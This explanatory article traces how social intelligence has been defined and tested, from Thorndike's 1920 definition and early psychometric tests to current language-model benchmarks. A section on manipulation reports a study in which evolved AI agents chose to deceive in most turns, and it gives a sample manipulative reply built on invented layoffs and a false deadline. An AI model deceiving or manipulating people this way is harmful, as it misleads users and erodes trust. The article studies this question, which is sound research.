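# How social intelligence is defined and measured in AI language models

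## What is social intelligence, and why was it hard to measure in people?

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and to act well in dealings with them. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the phrase its standard meaning in 1920, and psychologists have been building tests for it ever since, at first to sort students and job applicants. On most of these tests, high scorers tended to do well on ordinary intelligence tests too, and a high score was often a poor guide to how well someone got on with others. AI researchers now give similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and face many of the same problems.

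### Thorndike's definition and its rivals

In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article in *Harper's Monthly Magazine*, Thorndike (1920) argued that nobody has a single amount of a single kind of intelligence. He thought it enough for practical purposes to examine three kinds: mechanical intelligence, for dealing with things such as guns, boats and automobiles; abstract intelligence, for dealing with ideas and symbols; and social intelligence, for dealing with people. He defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", which he restated as the ability "to act wisely in human relations".

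Later readers found two abilities in that sentence. *Social Intelligence* (Weis and Süß, 2005), a review of eighty-odd years of human testing, separates a cognitive ability (understanding people) from a behavioural one (acting wisely among them). A person can have one without the other, for example by seeing exactly why a colleague is sulking and still saying something that makes it worse. "Wisely" is also hard to define. Thorndike remarked that a man who succeeds as a politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. A confidence man understands and manages people very well, but whether he acts wisely in human relations depends on whose interests count, which the definition does not specify.

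Weis and Süß's comparison of definitions shows that most later writers kept only one of the two halves. In 1927, the psychologists Fred Moss and Thelma Hunt defined social intelligence as "the ability to get along with others", which is about conduct. For Wedeck, in 1947, it meant judging other people's feelings, moods and motives correctly, which is about understanding, and a person could do this well without being liked. Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom moved further from the two-part definition in 1987 by treating social intelligence as a person's knowledge about the social world. On their view, what someone knows about dates, bosses or funerals matters more than how they rank on a scale.

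Three related terms overlap with social intelligence. Social competence is how effectively someone actually interacts with others, as distinct from the abilities behind it. Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who introduced it to psychology in 1990, described it as a subset of social intelligence. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend, know or feel, which falls under the understanding half of Thorndike's definition.

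### The first test

Psychologists call these qualities constructs, meaning that nobody can observe them directly and a tester must infer them from performance. To measure a construct, the tester needs an operationalisation, a choice of tasks and scoring rules that stand in for it. Thorndike sketched one in the same article. A child would look at photographs of women's faces and say which lady was worried, or which one the child would ask for help. But he distrusted the idea because he thought that for most purposes "a genuine situation with real persons is essential". People show social intelligence in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms, but a testing laboratory lacks the conditions they need to show it: other people to respond to, time to adapt their responses, and the chance to use face and voice.

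A paper test appeared within five years anyway. The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that October that 1,200 students at George Washington University, in Washington, had just faced a "social intelligence test" by Moss, who taught psychology there. He hoped to find out which of them were good mixers and would "get along in the world", and he had already tried the test on several thousand cases in the selection of policemen. By 1927 there were scores from 7,000 people to analyse in Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?*

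The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, as psychologists came to know it, went through several revisions. Weis and Süß describe a short form with five parts:

- Judgment in Social Situations: find a solution to a social problem.
- Memory for Names and Faces: pick out, from a larger group of photographs, the faces studied earlier.
- Observation of Human Behavior: mark statements about how people function as true or false.
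- Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words: read a remark and choose which of four mental states lies behind it.
- Sense of Humor: choose the best ending for a joke.

A candidate can finish all of this without dealing with anybody, which fits poorly with its authors' definition of social intelligence as getting along with others.

A test needs both reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which the same people would get about the same scores on another day, or on another set of similar items. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so it also needs construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Psychologists usually expect tests of the same construct to agree with one another (convergent validity) and to agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). Thorndike had put forward both expectations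 without using these terms. He expected "relatively great consistency" within each of his three intelligences and "relatively great disparity" between them, as when the best mechanic in a factory makes a bad foreman.

The George Washington test did poorly on both counts. A correlation measures how closely the scores on two tests agree. It is 0 when the scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a perfect line, and its square gives the share of variation they have in common. In 1928 Hunt reported a correlation of .54 between the social test and a test of abstract intelligence, or about 29 per cent in common. Later studies, which Weis and Süß summarise, found correlations with verbal intelligence as high as .70, or 49 per cent in common. The underlying abilities may be even more closely correlated, because random error in either test lowers the observed correlation. The standard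 correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both tests had a reliability of .80, an observed .70 would become .70/.80, or about .88. The test also showed no convincing agreement with other measures of social intelligence, so psychologists could learn more from a score about someone's verbal ability than about their social ability.

Some overlap between social and academic intelligence is to be expected. Thorndike said that a man notably intelligent in one respect will usually be above average in others, and Weis and Süß think that anything called an intelligence ought to correlate at least slightly with academic intelligence. But once researchers accounted for the overlap, they found little that was distinct to social intelligence.

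In *'That Woman'*, an account of his historical work on social intelligence, Frank Landy called the research from 1920 to the early 1960s a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that happened to correlate with one popular but, in his opinion, badly thought-out test. By 1960, according to Landy, most serious specialists in mental measurement had dismissed it. Landy's phrase is harsh, but it fits the history. The test was given to thousands of people first, and no one ever really explained why remembering faces and choosing punchlines should reflect a single ability.

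### Guilford's faces and cartoons

J. P. Guilford at the University of Southern California made the most ambitious attempt to solve this problem. He sorted all intellectual abilities by the mental operation involved, the kind of content it works on, and the kind of product that results. With five operations, four contents and six products, there are 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 possible abilities. He called one of the four contents "behavioural", and the 5 × 6 = 30 abilities that work on it made up his version of social intelligence. In *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, Guilford and Hoepfner (1966) defined behavioural content as information about people's attitudes, desires, moods, intentions and thoughts. They specified that it was "essentially non-verbal" to address the weakness of the George Washington test.

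Their tests therefore consisted mostly of pictures. In Faces, the test-taker finds the man's face that expresses the same feeling as a given woman's face. In Missing Cartoons, one of four drawings has to complete a comic strip so that the characters' thoughts and feelings make sense. Cartoon Predictions is a matter of choosing what will happen next. Social Translations was the exception, being made of words: the test-taker reads a remark that passes between two people and chooses another pair between whom it would mean something different. ("Come and see me after lunch" is one thing between friends and another between a head teacher and a pupil.)

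Maureen O'Sullivan, a junior member of the group, built 23 such tests with Richard de Mille during a five-year project. The early results looked good. The 1966 report lists all six abilities for understanding behavioural information as established, and O'Sullivan and Guilford found no substantial correlation between their tests and general intellectual ability. Weis and Süß review later work by others who used the tests. In 1982, Probst also found an ability independent of academic intelligence, but his different methods of assessing social intelligence did not share a common factor. (Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for many correlations.) Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton got a worse result in 1991, when they found that the picture tests shared a factor with the vocabulary section of a standard adult intelligence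 test and were almost unrelated to people's self-reported social skills.

Removing most of the words from the tests had not provided the "genuine situation" that Thorndike wanted. Hoepfner (1973), in *The Validity of Tests of Social Intelligence*, described the group's paper-and-pencil tests as "situation free", with photographs, drawings and cartoons of stereotypic behaviour. Leaving out the situation may have removed the thing to be measured. Weis (2008), in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct*, gives the example of a smile, which probably means happiness on somebody who has just passed an exam but may be ironic on somebody in a bad situation they cannot change. Most social signals that matter are ambiguous in this way, and a test-taker who doesn't know the situation can only give the usual interpretation.

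Guilford's line of work faded in the early 1970s, just as Landy thought it was beginning to show promise. At a psychology convention in 2005, he wondered aloud why "that woman" had abandoned it. O'Sullivan, who was in the audience, told him she "had a life to get on with". In a written reply printed with his piece, she gave other reasons. Computer programs could handle only thirty variables at a time, video was clumsy, good photographic reproduction was very expensive, and psychologists of the day cared about tangible behaviour and had little patience with hidden attributes. She also wrote that "no one knew enough". She complimented Landy's history of the earlier decades and didn't defend the George Washington test, but she did defend the idea that understanding other people is a measurable ability. She pointed out that Lee Cronbach, a leading critic of research on how people judge one another,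 had accepted in 1970 that at least one of her factors was clearly unique.

### Written answers and observed behaviour

Two studies after Guilford, both reported by Weis and Süß, show how much the answer depended on the method. In 1978 Keating gave people three written tests of social intelligence and three tests of academic intelligence. If social intelligence were a separate ability, the social tests should have agreed with one another more than with the academic ones. They did not, and factor analysis found no coherent grouping. Keating also examined predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts something outside the test. The social tests were no better than the academic tests at predicting how socially effective the participants' peers judged them to be.

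In 1983 Ford and Tisak assessed people's social skills in an interview rather than on a written test. Observers rated how effectively each person spoke, how appropriately they answered the interviewer's questions, and whether their nonverbal behaviour suited the occasion. The researchers also collected reports on social skill from the participants and from others who knew them. This time the social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with the academic measures, and they formed a separate factor.

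Observing behavior is not clearly a better way to measure social intelligence than a written test. An interview is only one kind of social situation, and someone who does well in it may be bad at comforting a friend. In 1984, Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient and rated them on skills such as putting the patient at ease, asking about emotional problems and explaining their decisions. Few of the ratings' correlations with academic intelligence were substantial, and some were negative, which made Weis and Süß doubt whether the ratings reflected an intelligence at all. In 1990, Stricker and Rock had people watch a video of a subordinate, reply aloud as the superior, and describe the situation in writing. The social measures in that study correlated with each other between −.08 and .37, and the written part correlated .30 with a verbal intelligence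 test.

Observation also takes a lot of work. Weis points out that every new type of situation needs its own rating scheme and trained raters, and that nobody can interview two hundred people at once. She thinks observation is better suited to measuring social competence, and so to providing outside evidence against which a test of the underlying ability can be checked.

In 1996, Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer offered an explanation, which Weis and Süß take up, for why paper tests of social intelligence tend to measure academic ability. A social task overlaps more with academic tests when the material is unfamiliar, when it runs against what people expect, and when the task is highly structured. People then have to work out the answer step by step, much as in an ordinary intelligence test, and habits built up over years of dealing with others help less. Weis and Süß add that written items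 tend to meet all three conditions. Readers take in word by word what they would see and hear all at once in life from a person's face, tone and posture.

As early as 1937, Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein doubted "whether any test which is predominantly verbal can measure social ability" (quoted in Weis). A hypothetical multiple-choice item illustrates their concern: "Anna has just lost a promotion to Ben. She says to him, 'Congratulations, you must be thrilled.' What is Anna feeling?" To answer, a reader has to parse the sentences, keep track of who got what, draw an inference, and compare the wording of four options. At an office party, the hard part would be noticing Anna and knowing that the promotion matters, but the item's writer has already done that for the reader.

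The use of words cannot fully explain why tests failed to separate social from academic ability. Some nonverbal tests separated the two better than Keating's written ones did. In one by Barnes and Sternberg, people looked at photographs of a man and a woman and judged whether they were a real couple or strangers. But other picture tests, such as those in the Riggio study, did no better than written tests. A multiple-choice cartoon is still a highly structured task with one correct answer.

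### Separating the ability from the method

Psychologists may often have been measuring the effects of their own methods rather than social intelligence. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for this problem, called the multitrait-multimethod design. The researcher measures at least two constructs ("traits"), each by at least two methods, and examines all the correlations together. In the invented example below, the figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each measure's agreement with itself.

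| | Social, written test | Academic, written test | Social, interview rating | Academic, interview rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, written test | (.85) | | | |
| Academic, written test | .65 | (.90) | | |
| Social, interview rating | .25 | .15 | (.80) | |
| Academic, interview rating | .20 | .50 | .45 | (.80) |

In this example, the two academic measures correlate .50, even though one is a paper test and the other is a rating of how someone talks through a problem. The two social measures correlate only .25. The written social test correlates much more strongly (.65) with the written academic test, which shares its format, than with the social rating, which is meant to measure the same ability. These results don't support calling the written social test a measure of social intelligence.

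Using only some of these measures would mislead researchers in opposite directions. A researcher with only the written tests would find a correlation of .65 and conclude that social intelligence is the same as academic intelligence. One who compared the social interview with the written academic test would find a correlation of .15 and conclude that social intelligence is a distinct ability, although the correlation is lower partly because a rating is being compared with an exam. The .45 correlation between the two interview ratings shows another risk, that raters who like a person may score them higher on everything.

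Some studies' results may reflect how the data were collected rather than differences between abilities or traits. Brown and Anthony (1990) collected self-ratings and peer ratings of both social behaviour and personality, along with a test of intellectual performance. Three factors emerged: academic intelligence, all the peer ratings, and all the self-ratings. Weis and Süß read this as a warning, because the ratings had grouped by who gave them and social behaviour had not separated from personality. A 2005 thesis by Morrison may have the same problem. Among 247 people, self-report measures of social competence fell under four factors and a test of emotional intelligence formed a fifth, which Morrison took to suggest that social competence and emotional intelligence are distinct constructs. They may be distinct, but the emotional intelligence test scores people on tasks while the other measures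 rely on self-report, so the difference in method could produce much the same result.

Starting in 1995, researchers applied the full design to social intelligence, and the results were inconsistent but better than earlier work suggested they would be. In one study, Wong and colleagues found that social perception (reading expressions and the feelings behind remarks) correlated .67 with academic ability and only .54 with how well people conducted a first conversation with someone of the opposite sex. In another, they could separate social insight and social knowledge from academic intelligence, but not social perception from social insight. Jones and Day found in 1997 that the ability to produce many interpretations of an ambiguous scene was distinct from academic problem solving, but social knowledge was not. In 2000, Lee and colleagues did separate social knowledge from academic intelligence.

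Weis and Süß ran a study with written, pictorial and video tasks. After they statistically removed the effect of verbal material on scores, three abilities remained: social understanding, social memory and social knowledge. These correlated between .42 and .50 with one another and were distinguishable from academic intelligence. Scores on them did not agree with people's reports of their own social skills, which mostly followed personality. So there is decent evidence of several related social abilities that are not just academic ability. There is much less evidence that different methods give matching results for any one of them, or that a single "social intelligence" score is the right summary.

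### Who sets the answer key?

All these studies assume that someone knows the right answers. That assumption is uncontroversial in arithmetic, but the answer key for a social test, meaning the responses that count as correct, has to come from people. Weis distinguishes three sources for it: the person the item is about, the majority of a group, or a panel of experts.

Suppose test-takers watch a short film of a woman hearing that her brother will organise this year's family gathering, then rate how relieved she is from 1 to 5. The most direct way to score their answers is to compare them with the woman's own rating, a method testers call target scoring. It requires real people instead of actors or drawings, and Weis filmed and recorded friends and relatives for her tests. But people misread their own feelings and conceal some of them. If the woman is hurt at being replaced and will not admit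 it, a perceptive viewer loses marks for noticing. Her rating also cannot settle questions about anything besides her state of mind, such as whether her brother should have asked her first.

Group consensus scoring does not rely on anyone's private feelings. The tester gives the item to many people and treats the most common answer as right, or gives each answer credit in proportion to how many people chose it. This is easy to apply and always produces an answer key, but it cannot identify people who are more perceptive than the group. If 70 per cent take an ironic smile for happiness and 10 per cent notice the irony, proportional scoring gives .70 to those who missed it and .10 to those who saw it. This is more likely to happen with subtle items, so the method works worst on the items needed to identify very able people.

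Experts might provide a better standard for scoring. Tests of practical judgement at work often use a panel of experts to rate possible actions, and test-takers lose marks according to how far their ratings are from the panel's average. If the average is 4.2, an answer of 4 is off by 0.2 and an answer of 2 is off by 2.2. A cautious person who never uses the ends of the scale loses marks for that habit, so Weis describes a correction by Legree that first puts everyone's ratings on a common scale. Finding the experts is harder. A company can identify its successful managers, but there are no certified experts in friendship, and choosing people for their social intelligence requires already having a way to measure it. A panel's ratings also reflect its own social norms. Weis and Süß accept that any assessment of social knowledge is subject to cultural values and standards, and they similarly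 criticized the George Washington test because success seemed to depend on understanding a certain social milieu.

Some researchers avoid using an answer key with a single right answer. Jones and Day asked people to list as many interpretations of a scene as they could, and scored them on the number of ideas. This risks rewarding people who simply write a lot.

The choice of scoring key affects the two halves of Thorndike's definition differently. Questions about understanding at least sometimes have a factual answer, such as whether the woman in the film was relieved. For acting wisely, there is no target person whose report could settle the answer. Someone has to decide what the wise action would have been, so a test of acting wisely measures agreement with whoever decided.

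Researchers face many of the same choices when they test a language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to respond to requests. They compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. When a fixed answer key won't work, they often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

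## What do AI researchers mean by social intelligence in a language model?

AI researchers use at least five definitions of social intelligence, and a model can do well under one and badly under another. Thorndike's phrase covers both understanding and acting, but some of these definitions cover only understanding, and others cover mostly acting. One also requires the model to stay in character, which psychologists had little reason to require of people. The literature review *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025) calls the notion of social intelligence in AI "fragmented and inconsistently defined".

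It helps to apply the definitions to a sample item from *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which human raters compare models' replies. Alex and Jamie used to work at the same tech company. Alex left three years ago to start a business, which has just raised a new round of investment. Jamie stayed, became a middle manager, and now faces a departmental reorganisation. They meet in a café, where Jamie mentions that three people left his department last month and that the company isn't replacing them. He has worked three weekends in a row and was answering emails at 2 a.m. the other day. The model has to write what Alex says next.

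### Understanding people

Social commonsense is knowledge of what people usually want, feel and do. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built the first large benchmark for it, *Social IQa*, with about 38,000 multiple-choice questions. They describe social and emotional intelligence as what lets humans "reason about the mental states of others and their likely actions". In one question, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model has to choose the reason, which is so that nobody else could hear. The researchers wanted machines to have social commonsense so that, for example, an AI assistant would know to call for help when an elderly person falls. They expected language models to lack it because models learn from text, and people seldom write down what everybody knows.

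A question of this kind about the café might be "How does Jamie feel about Alex's funding?", with "envious" among the options. That answer is wrong because, according to the scene's description, Jamie isn't jealous, and Alex's success has made him quietly re-examine his own position. Envy is a sensible guess from the two men's careers alone, so a model that correctly predicts what people usually feel could still misjudge what Jamie feels.

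Other researchers therefore focus on theory of mind. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) define social intelligence and theory of mind together, as reasoning about "the different mental states, intents, and reactions of all people involved". Their standard example is an old psychological test in which Ann moves a ball while Sally is out of the room, and the test-taker has to work out that Sally will look for it where she left it. They wanted assistants that could, for example, make sure an alarm is on when someone has a job interview the next morning.

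The café example becomes a question of this kind if a mutual friend has told Alex that Jamie is applying for jobs elsewhere, and Jamie doesn't know that Alex knows. What does Jamie think Alex knows about Jamie's plans? To answer, the model has to keep track of who has learned what, and general knowledge of reorganisations doesn't help. In practice the two definitions overlap. The 2022 paper, for example, used *Social IQa* questions as one of its two tests of theory of mind.

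Neither definition requires Alex to say anything, so a model could answer both questions correctly and still write a reply that upsets Jamie.

### Reaching a goal

A third definition is based on results. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, define social intelligence as the ability "to achieve objectives" among a varying number of agents who talk to one another over time and whose interests partly coincide and partly clash. They object to definitions that list component abilities, such as theory of mind, influencing others and conflict management. They argue that such lists can be intuitive but "lack a unifying principle", and that it isn't clear how the abilities relate to actual success with other people. So they measure success first, as reward in games, and then look for what produced it.

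The idea comes from a hypothesis in AI called "reward is enough". According to this hypothesis, pursuing reward can by itself produce the abilities people call intelligence, including social ones. Honesty and cooperation fit the hypothesis because they often bring reward when the same players meet repeatedly. In the games, the strongest predictors of an agent's success were its influence over the others and how easily they could predict its behavior. Theory of mind was among the weakest predictors. If this result holds outside these games, the second and third definitions describe rather different abilities.

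Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) also define social intelligence by goals in *SocialEval*, a benchmark of branching stories. They say it equips people "to behave wisely in navigating social interactions to achieve social goals". They keep Thorndike's "wisely", but count a story as a success when the protagonist achieves their goal. Because an ending reveals little about how the protagonist reached it, they test separately whether the model can pick the line that shows a given skill, such as persuasion or anger management.

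We have to give Alex a goal before we can apply a goal-based definition to the café example. Suppose he wants to hire Jamie this week at a low salary. He might say, "They're not replacing those three because your whole team is next. I can hold a job for you until Friday, but it pays less than you're on now." Alex has made up both the layoffs and the deadline, but his reply still achieves his goal if Jamie signs.

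### Behaving appropriately

Most people would say that Alex has behaved badly, and the last two definitions can take that into account. Wang and colleagues define social intelligence in three parts: inferring "one's own and others' mental states", behaving in ways that suit the social context, and keeping a consistent role throughout. They complain that earlier benchmarks each tested only one or two of these. They regard inferring mental states as a prerequisite and appropriate behaviour as the part that varies most between situations. They include role consistency because people have it naturally, while a language model may drift out of character.

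A reply that meets this definition might be: "Three weekends running is awful. Do you want to talk about it, or would you rather have an hour off from it?" This reply fails under the goal-based definition because it doesn't get Jamie hired. A third reply fails the role requirement: "It sounds as though you are going through a stressful time. Remember to prioritise self-care and consider speaking to a professional." It is kind and right about the strain Jamie is under, but hardly anyone talks to an old colleague like that over coffee.

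In *NICE*, a benchmark named after norms, interaction, cognition and experience, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define social intelligence as "the capacity to understand, integrate into, and adapt to social environments". They describe it as a three-stage process in which a person or model takes in and interprets social cues, chooses what to say or do, and then learns from how others respond. Social norms, which for them include cultural rules, moral constraints and responsibilities, regulate all three stages. They assembled this framework from eight theories of human social intelligence and the judgements of 23 experts. They wanted to trace a failure to a particular ability, which is not possible from an overall score alone.

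The learning stage matters once the conversation continues. Suppose Jamie answers Alex's kind question with "It's fine. How's the new office?" He has declined the invitation to discuss his workload, so Alex should talk about the office. A model that returns to the workload with more sympathy has failed to use this feedback, though a rater who saw only its first reply would have found nothing wrong with it.

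The table compares the three replies, assuming that Alex's only goal is to hire Jamie. In the first two rows, a reply passes if it shows the right understanding.

| Definition | False warning and job offer | "Do you want to talk about it?" | Advice on self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social commonsense | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inferring mental states | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reaching goals | Pass, if Jamie signs | Fail | Fail |
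| Appropriate behaviour in a consistent role | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Perceiving, responding and learning under norms | Fail | Pass so far | Middling |

The false warning passes three of the five. It also works only because Alex has read Jamie well enough to notice what Jamie is afraid of.

### How researchers have sorted the definitions

In *Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) divide social intelligence into three types. Cognitive intelligence is understanding others' intents, beliefs and emotions. Situational intelligence is awareness of the social event, the norms and culture that apply to it, and who is speaking. Behavioural intelligence is communicating and acting to achieve social goals. They classified 480 datasets from papers on language processing published between 2001 and October 2023. Of these, 64.2 per cent dealt mainly with the cognitive type,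 22.7 per cent with the behavioural and 3.8 per cent with the situational, while 9.4 per cent covered more than one. Very few dealt with moral values or social norms. For two decades, "social intelligence" in this field therefore mostly meant understanding others. The goal-based and conduct-based benchmarks described above all date from 2025 or 2026.

Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) follow the psychologists more closely in their position paper *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*. They adopt five competencies from the line of work that Weis and Süß began (social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning and creativity) and add a sixth, social interaction, the ability to engage with others while each side adjusts to the other. They also warn that the qualities test-makers want to label, such as rapport or tension, exist only through people's interpretations. Alex might describe the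 mood at the café table as tense and Jamie might not, and an onlooker's label would not settle who was right.

*Social Intelligence in the Age of LLMs*, a conference tutorial by Zhu, Majumder and colleagues (2025), divides the subject into four themes: culture and norms, social reasoning, speakers' demographics, and social agents. Under social agents, it describes the human ability to balance several social goals at once. This complicates the goal-based definition, because a real Alex would probably want to hire Jamie, keep him as a friend and avoid seeming smug, and the false warning serves only the first goal.

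### Does a skilled manipulator count?

Language models, like Thorndike's confidence man, could use social skill to deceive people. *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tests what it calls behavioural intelligence by asking models which of two replies changed somebody's mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The original poster's verdict determines the correct answer. The winning reply must also have more upvotes than the losing one, which is some check on quality, but readers can upvote a misleading argument as easily as an honest one.

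The best argument for counting the manipulator as socially intelligent is that a friend and a fraudster could use the same insight into Jamie's fears. Mixing skill with goodwill in one score also makes it harder to judge how dangerous a model is, because a low score could mean that the model cannot manipulate people or that it can but doesn't. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), then at Google DeepMind, similarly separate a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do), and they put alignment with human values among the propensities. Shoresh and colleagues note that socially inept agents and socially "super-intelligent" ones both pose ethical risks, and a test that rewarded kindness could miss the second kind.

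Zhou and colleagues set some of their stories in what they call antisocial worlds, where the protagonist's success harms other people's interests. They found that models tended to choose the more positive option even when that meant missing the goal, and that human players adapted more flexibly. Under the researchers' definition, this behaviour counts against the models, though a developer who had trained a model to be considerate might reasonably regard it as a success.

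One argument for including good conduct in the definition of social intelligence is that developers train models to do well on benchmarks, and a model trained on results alone may learn to lie. *Evolving Deception* (2026) examined agents that evolved their strategies to win. In the neutral condition, which did not guide agents toward deception, agents running on Google's Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns, and those running on Qwen, a Chinese model, in 60 per cent.

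Even without deception, a model can be better than another at reaching its goals but do less for the relationship. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reach its goals in conversation without wasting words. On a role-playing benchmark called SOTOPIA, their method had the highest goal score of the methods they compared (5.61), but it scored only 0.82 for its effect on the relationship. Another method had a lower goal score (5.28) but a higher relationship score (1.49).

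Ordinary usage also seems to favour including good conduct, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026. When participants described what makes an AI agent seem socially intelligent, 27 per cent mentioned expressing empathy, 25 per cent offering help unprompted, and 14.5 per cent following social norms. People who thought that current agents understand right and wrong were also more likely to think them socially intelligent (correlation .55). But every quality in the survey correlated with perceived social intelligence, so part of this correlation may reflect a general liking for AI. An agent could also understand right and wrong without caring about it, as a good manipulator does.

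According to the critical review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), the SOTOPIA benchmark scores believability, knowledge, secrets, relationships, social rules, and financial and material benefits. The separate scores are more informative than their average, because in an average a high score for financial benefits can offset a low score for following social rules.

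On balance, the case for leaving intentions out of the definition of social intelligence is stronger, provided that testers report harm to others alongside success. Including norms in the definition would not exclude manipulators. A test can check whether a model recognises the decent reply, but a con artist can usually recognise it too, because he needs to know what an honest friend would say in order to sound like one.

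### Is staying in character part of it?

Wang and colleagues call role-playing the foundation of a character, and there is a good argument for counting it as part of social intelligence. People can deal with one another because they stay more or less the same from one minute to the next. If Alex is a tired founder in one reply and recites generic wellness advice in the next, Jamie cannot tell whom he is talking to or what to expect from him. In Shoresh and colleagues' games, agents whose actions others could predict tended to do better, which offers some indirect support. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) also counts taking on and recognising roles among an agent's social competencies, and describes roles as including permissions and responsibilities. Alex can offer Jamie a job because he runs a company, but the waiter can't, and a model that lost track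 of this would be making a social mistake.

The case against requiring consistency is that it looks more like acting than like dealing with people. Someone can be consistent without being socially able, and socially able people change their tone and vocabulary to suit the setting, such as a meeting or a funeral. The definitions from human psychology didn't require consistency, and adding it makes a low score harder to interpret, because a model playing Alex might understand Jamie perfectly and still not sound like Alex. Comments from Wang and colleagues' own raters support this objection. They were fairly balanced on role-playing but overwhelmingly negative on reasoning about minds and behaviour, and the researchers conclude that tests built on role-play may overestimate social intelligence.

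"Consistency" here means both keeping to facts and commitments and keeping to a style of speech. A model playing Alex should remember that he left the company three years ago and should stand by an offer he made two minutes earlier. Other people rely on this kind of consistency, so it is part of dealing with them well. A role-playing test also needs a consistent style of speech, because raters cannot judge how Alex behaves if the model has stopped playing him, but that style is not clearly part of social intelligence.

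### A human participant or an assistant?

The self-care reply was wrong for Alex, but it would be unremarkable, if a little stiff, from a chatbot that Jamie had told about his 2 a.m. emails and asked for advice. The chatbot could also use Alex's line, "Three weekends running is awful," but if it reminisced about the old office, it would be making things up. Wang and colleagues include both kinds of role in their scenarios. In some, the model plays a character in a story, and in others it has to serve a user's needs.

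Burnell and colleagues argue for a human standard. They define "social cognition", their nearest equivalent to social intelligence, as the ability "to process and interpret social information and to respond appropriately in social ...". To measure it, they would test the system and a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks under the same conditions, and report what percentage of the adults the system outperforms. This gives a score meaning outside the benchmark. It also prevents a developer from defining a chatbot's role to exclude whatever it does badly. A human standard is also the right one when researchers use models to simulate people.

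An assistant that behaved like a typical adult would often behave badly. Friends take sides, hold grudges and change the subject to themselves, and people forgive this because they do the same. AI systems also take on roles that few people have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the social intelligence that AI agents need when they assign work to humans. The agent should respect the dignity of human labour, avoid making people feel micromanaged by an algorithm, manage differences in authority, and know when to interrupt and when to keep quiet.

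What people want from an AI also varies with its role. Mathur and colleagues asked survey participants to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would seek out various services, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A chatbot that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls scored highest, at 0.71. A robot under remote human control that notices when somebody is overwhelmed with work and suggests a break scored lowest, at 0.43. Many people did not want this help from the robot, though a good friend would do roughly the same thing. The scenarios differed in several ways at once, so the survey cannot show which difference mattered.

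If human resemblance is the standard, a chatbot that talks like a person may get credit for social understanding it hasn't demonstrated. In the same survey, 31.5 per cent of participants named humanlike communication as a sign of social intelligence. Mathur and colleagues argue that evaluators should separate what an agent reliably does from what users credit it with.

Human performance is a fair standard for questions about understanding, because what a person believes is the same whether a friend or a chatbot is trying to infer it. But the right thing to say to that person depends on who is speaking, so a test of conduct has to specify the model's role before anyone can grade its reply.

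## What do questions with fixed answers measure?

The simplest social test for a language model consists of a short story (a vignette), a question about it and a few possible answers, one of which the tester has already marked as correct. The model picks an answer, a program compares it with the answer key, and the share of matches is the model's accuracy. Because nobody has to judge the answers by hand, a tester can give dozens of models the same thousands of questions.

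An accuracy of 80 per cent means little unless we also know how people score and what guessing would score, which is 33 per cent with three options. People rarely reach 100 per cent on social questions, partly because they make mistakes and partly because they disagree with whoever wrote the answer key. The keys come from crowd workers, psychological theories, expert panels and occasionally plain fact, and a high score means something different in each case.

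### Keys made by majority vote

Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built *Social IQa* from ATOMIC, a database of about 24,000 everyday events with their usual causes and effects. Each event is a bare outline, such as a person spilling something all over the floor. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, added names and details, then wrote a question and some correct answers. In one finished item, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared and made a huge mess. What will Alex want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess?

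Writing good wrong answers was harder. People who write wrong answers on purpose tend to do it in a recognisable style, which a model can learn without understanding the story. So the researchers also used, as wrong answers, responses that workers had given to a different question about the same story. For example, having slippery hands is a sensible answer to what happened before the spill, but it doesn't make sense as something Alex will want to do next.

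Five workers then answered each test question. The majority's choice counted as the correct answer, and the researchers threw out questions that had no majority. BERT-large, a Google language model that they had first trained on about 33,000 of the questions, scored 64.5 per cent, while a new group of workers scored 84.4 per cent. The method used for the wrong answers only partly worked, because BERT-large still got 45.5 per cent right when given only the three answers, without the story or question.

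As of November 2026, the best of the eleven scores on LLM Reference's *SocialIQA* leaderboard was 80.1 per cent, for a model from the Chinese company Tencent. The leaderboard has no current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The test's answer key isn't good enough to support the conclusion that models are only a few points behind people at social commonsense.

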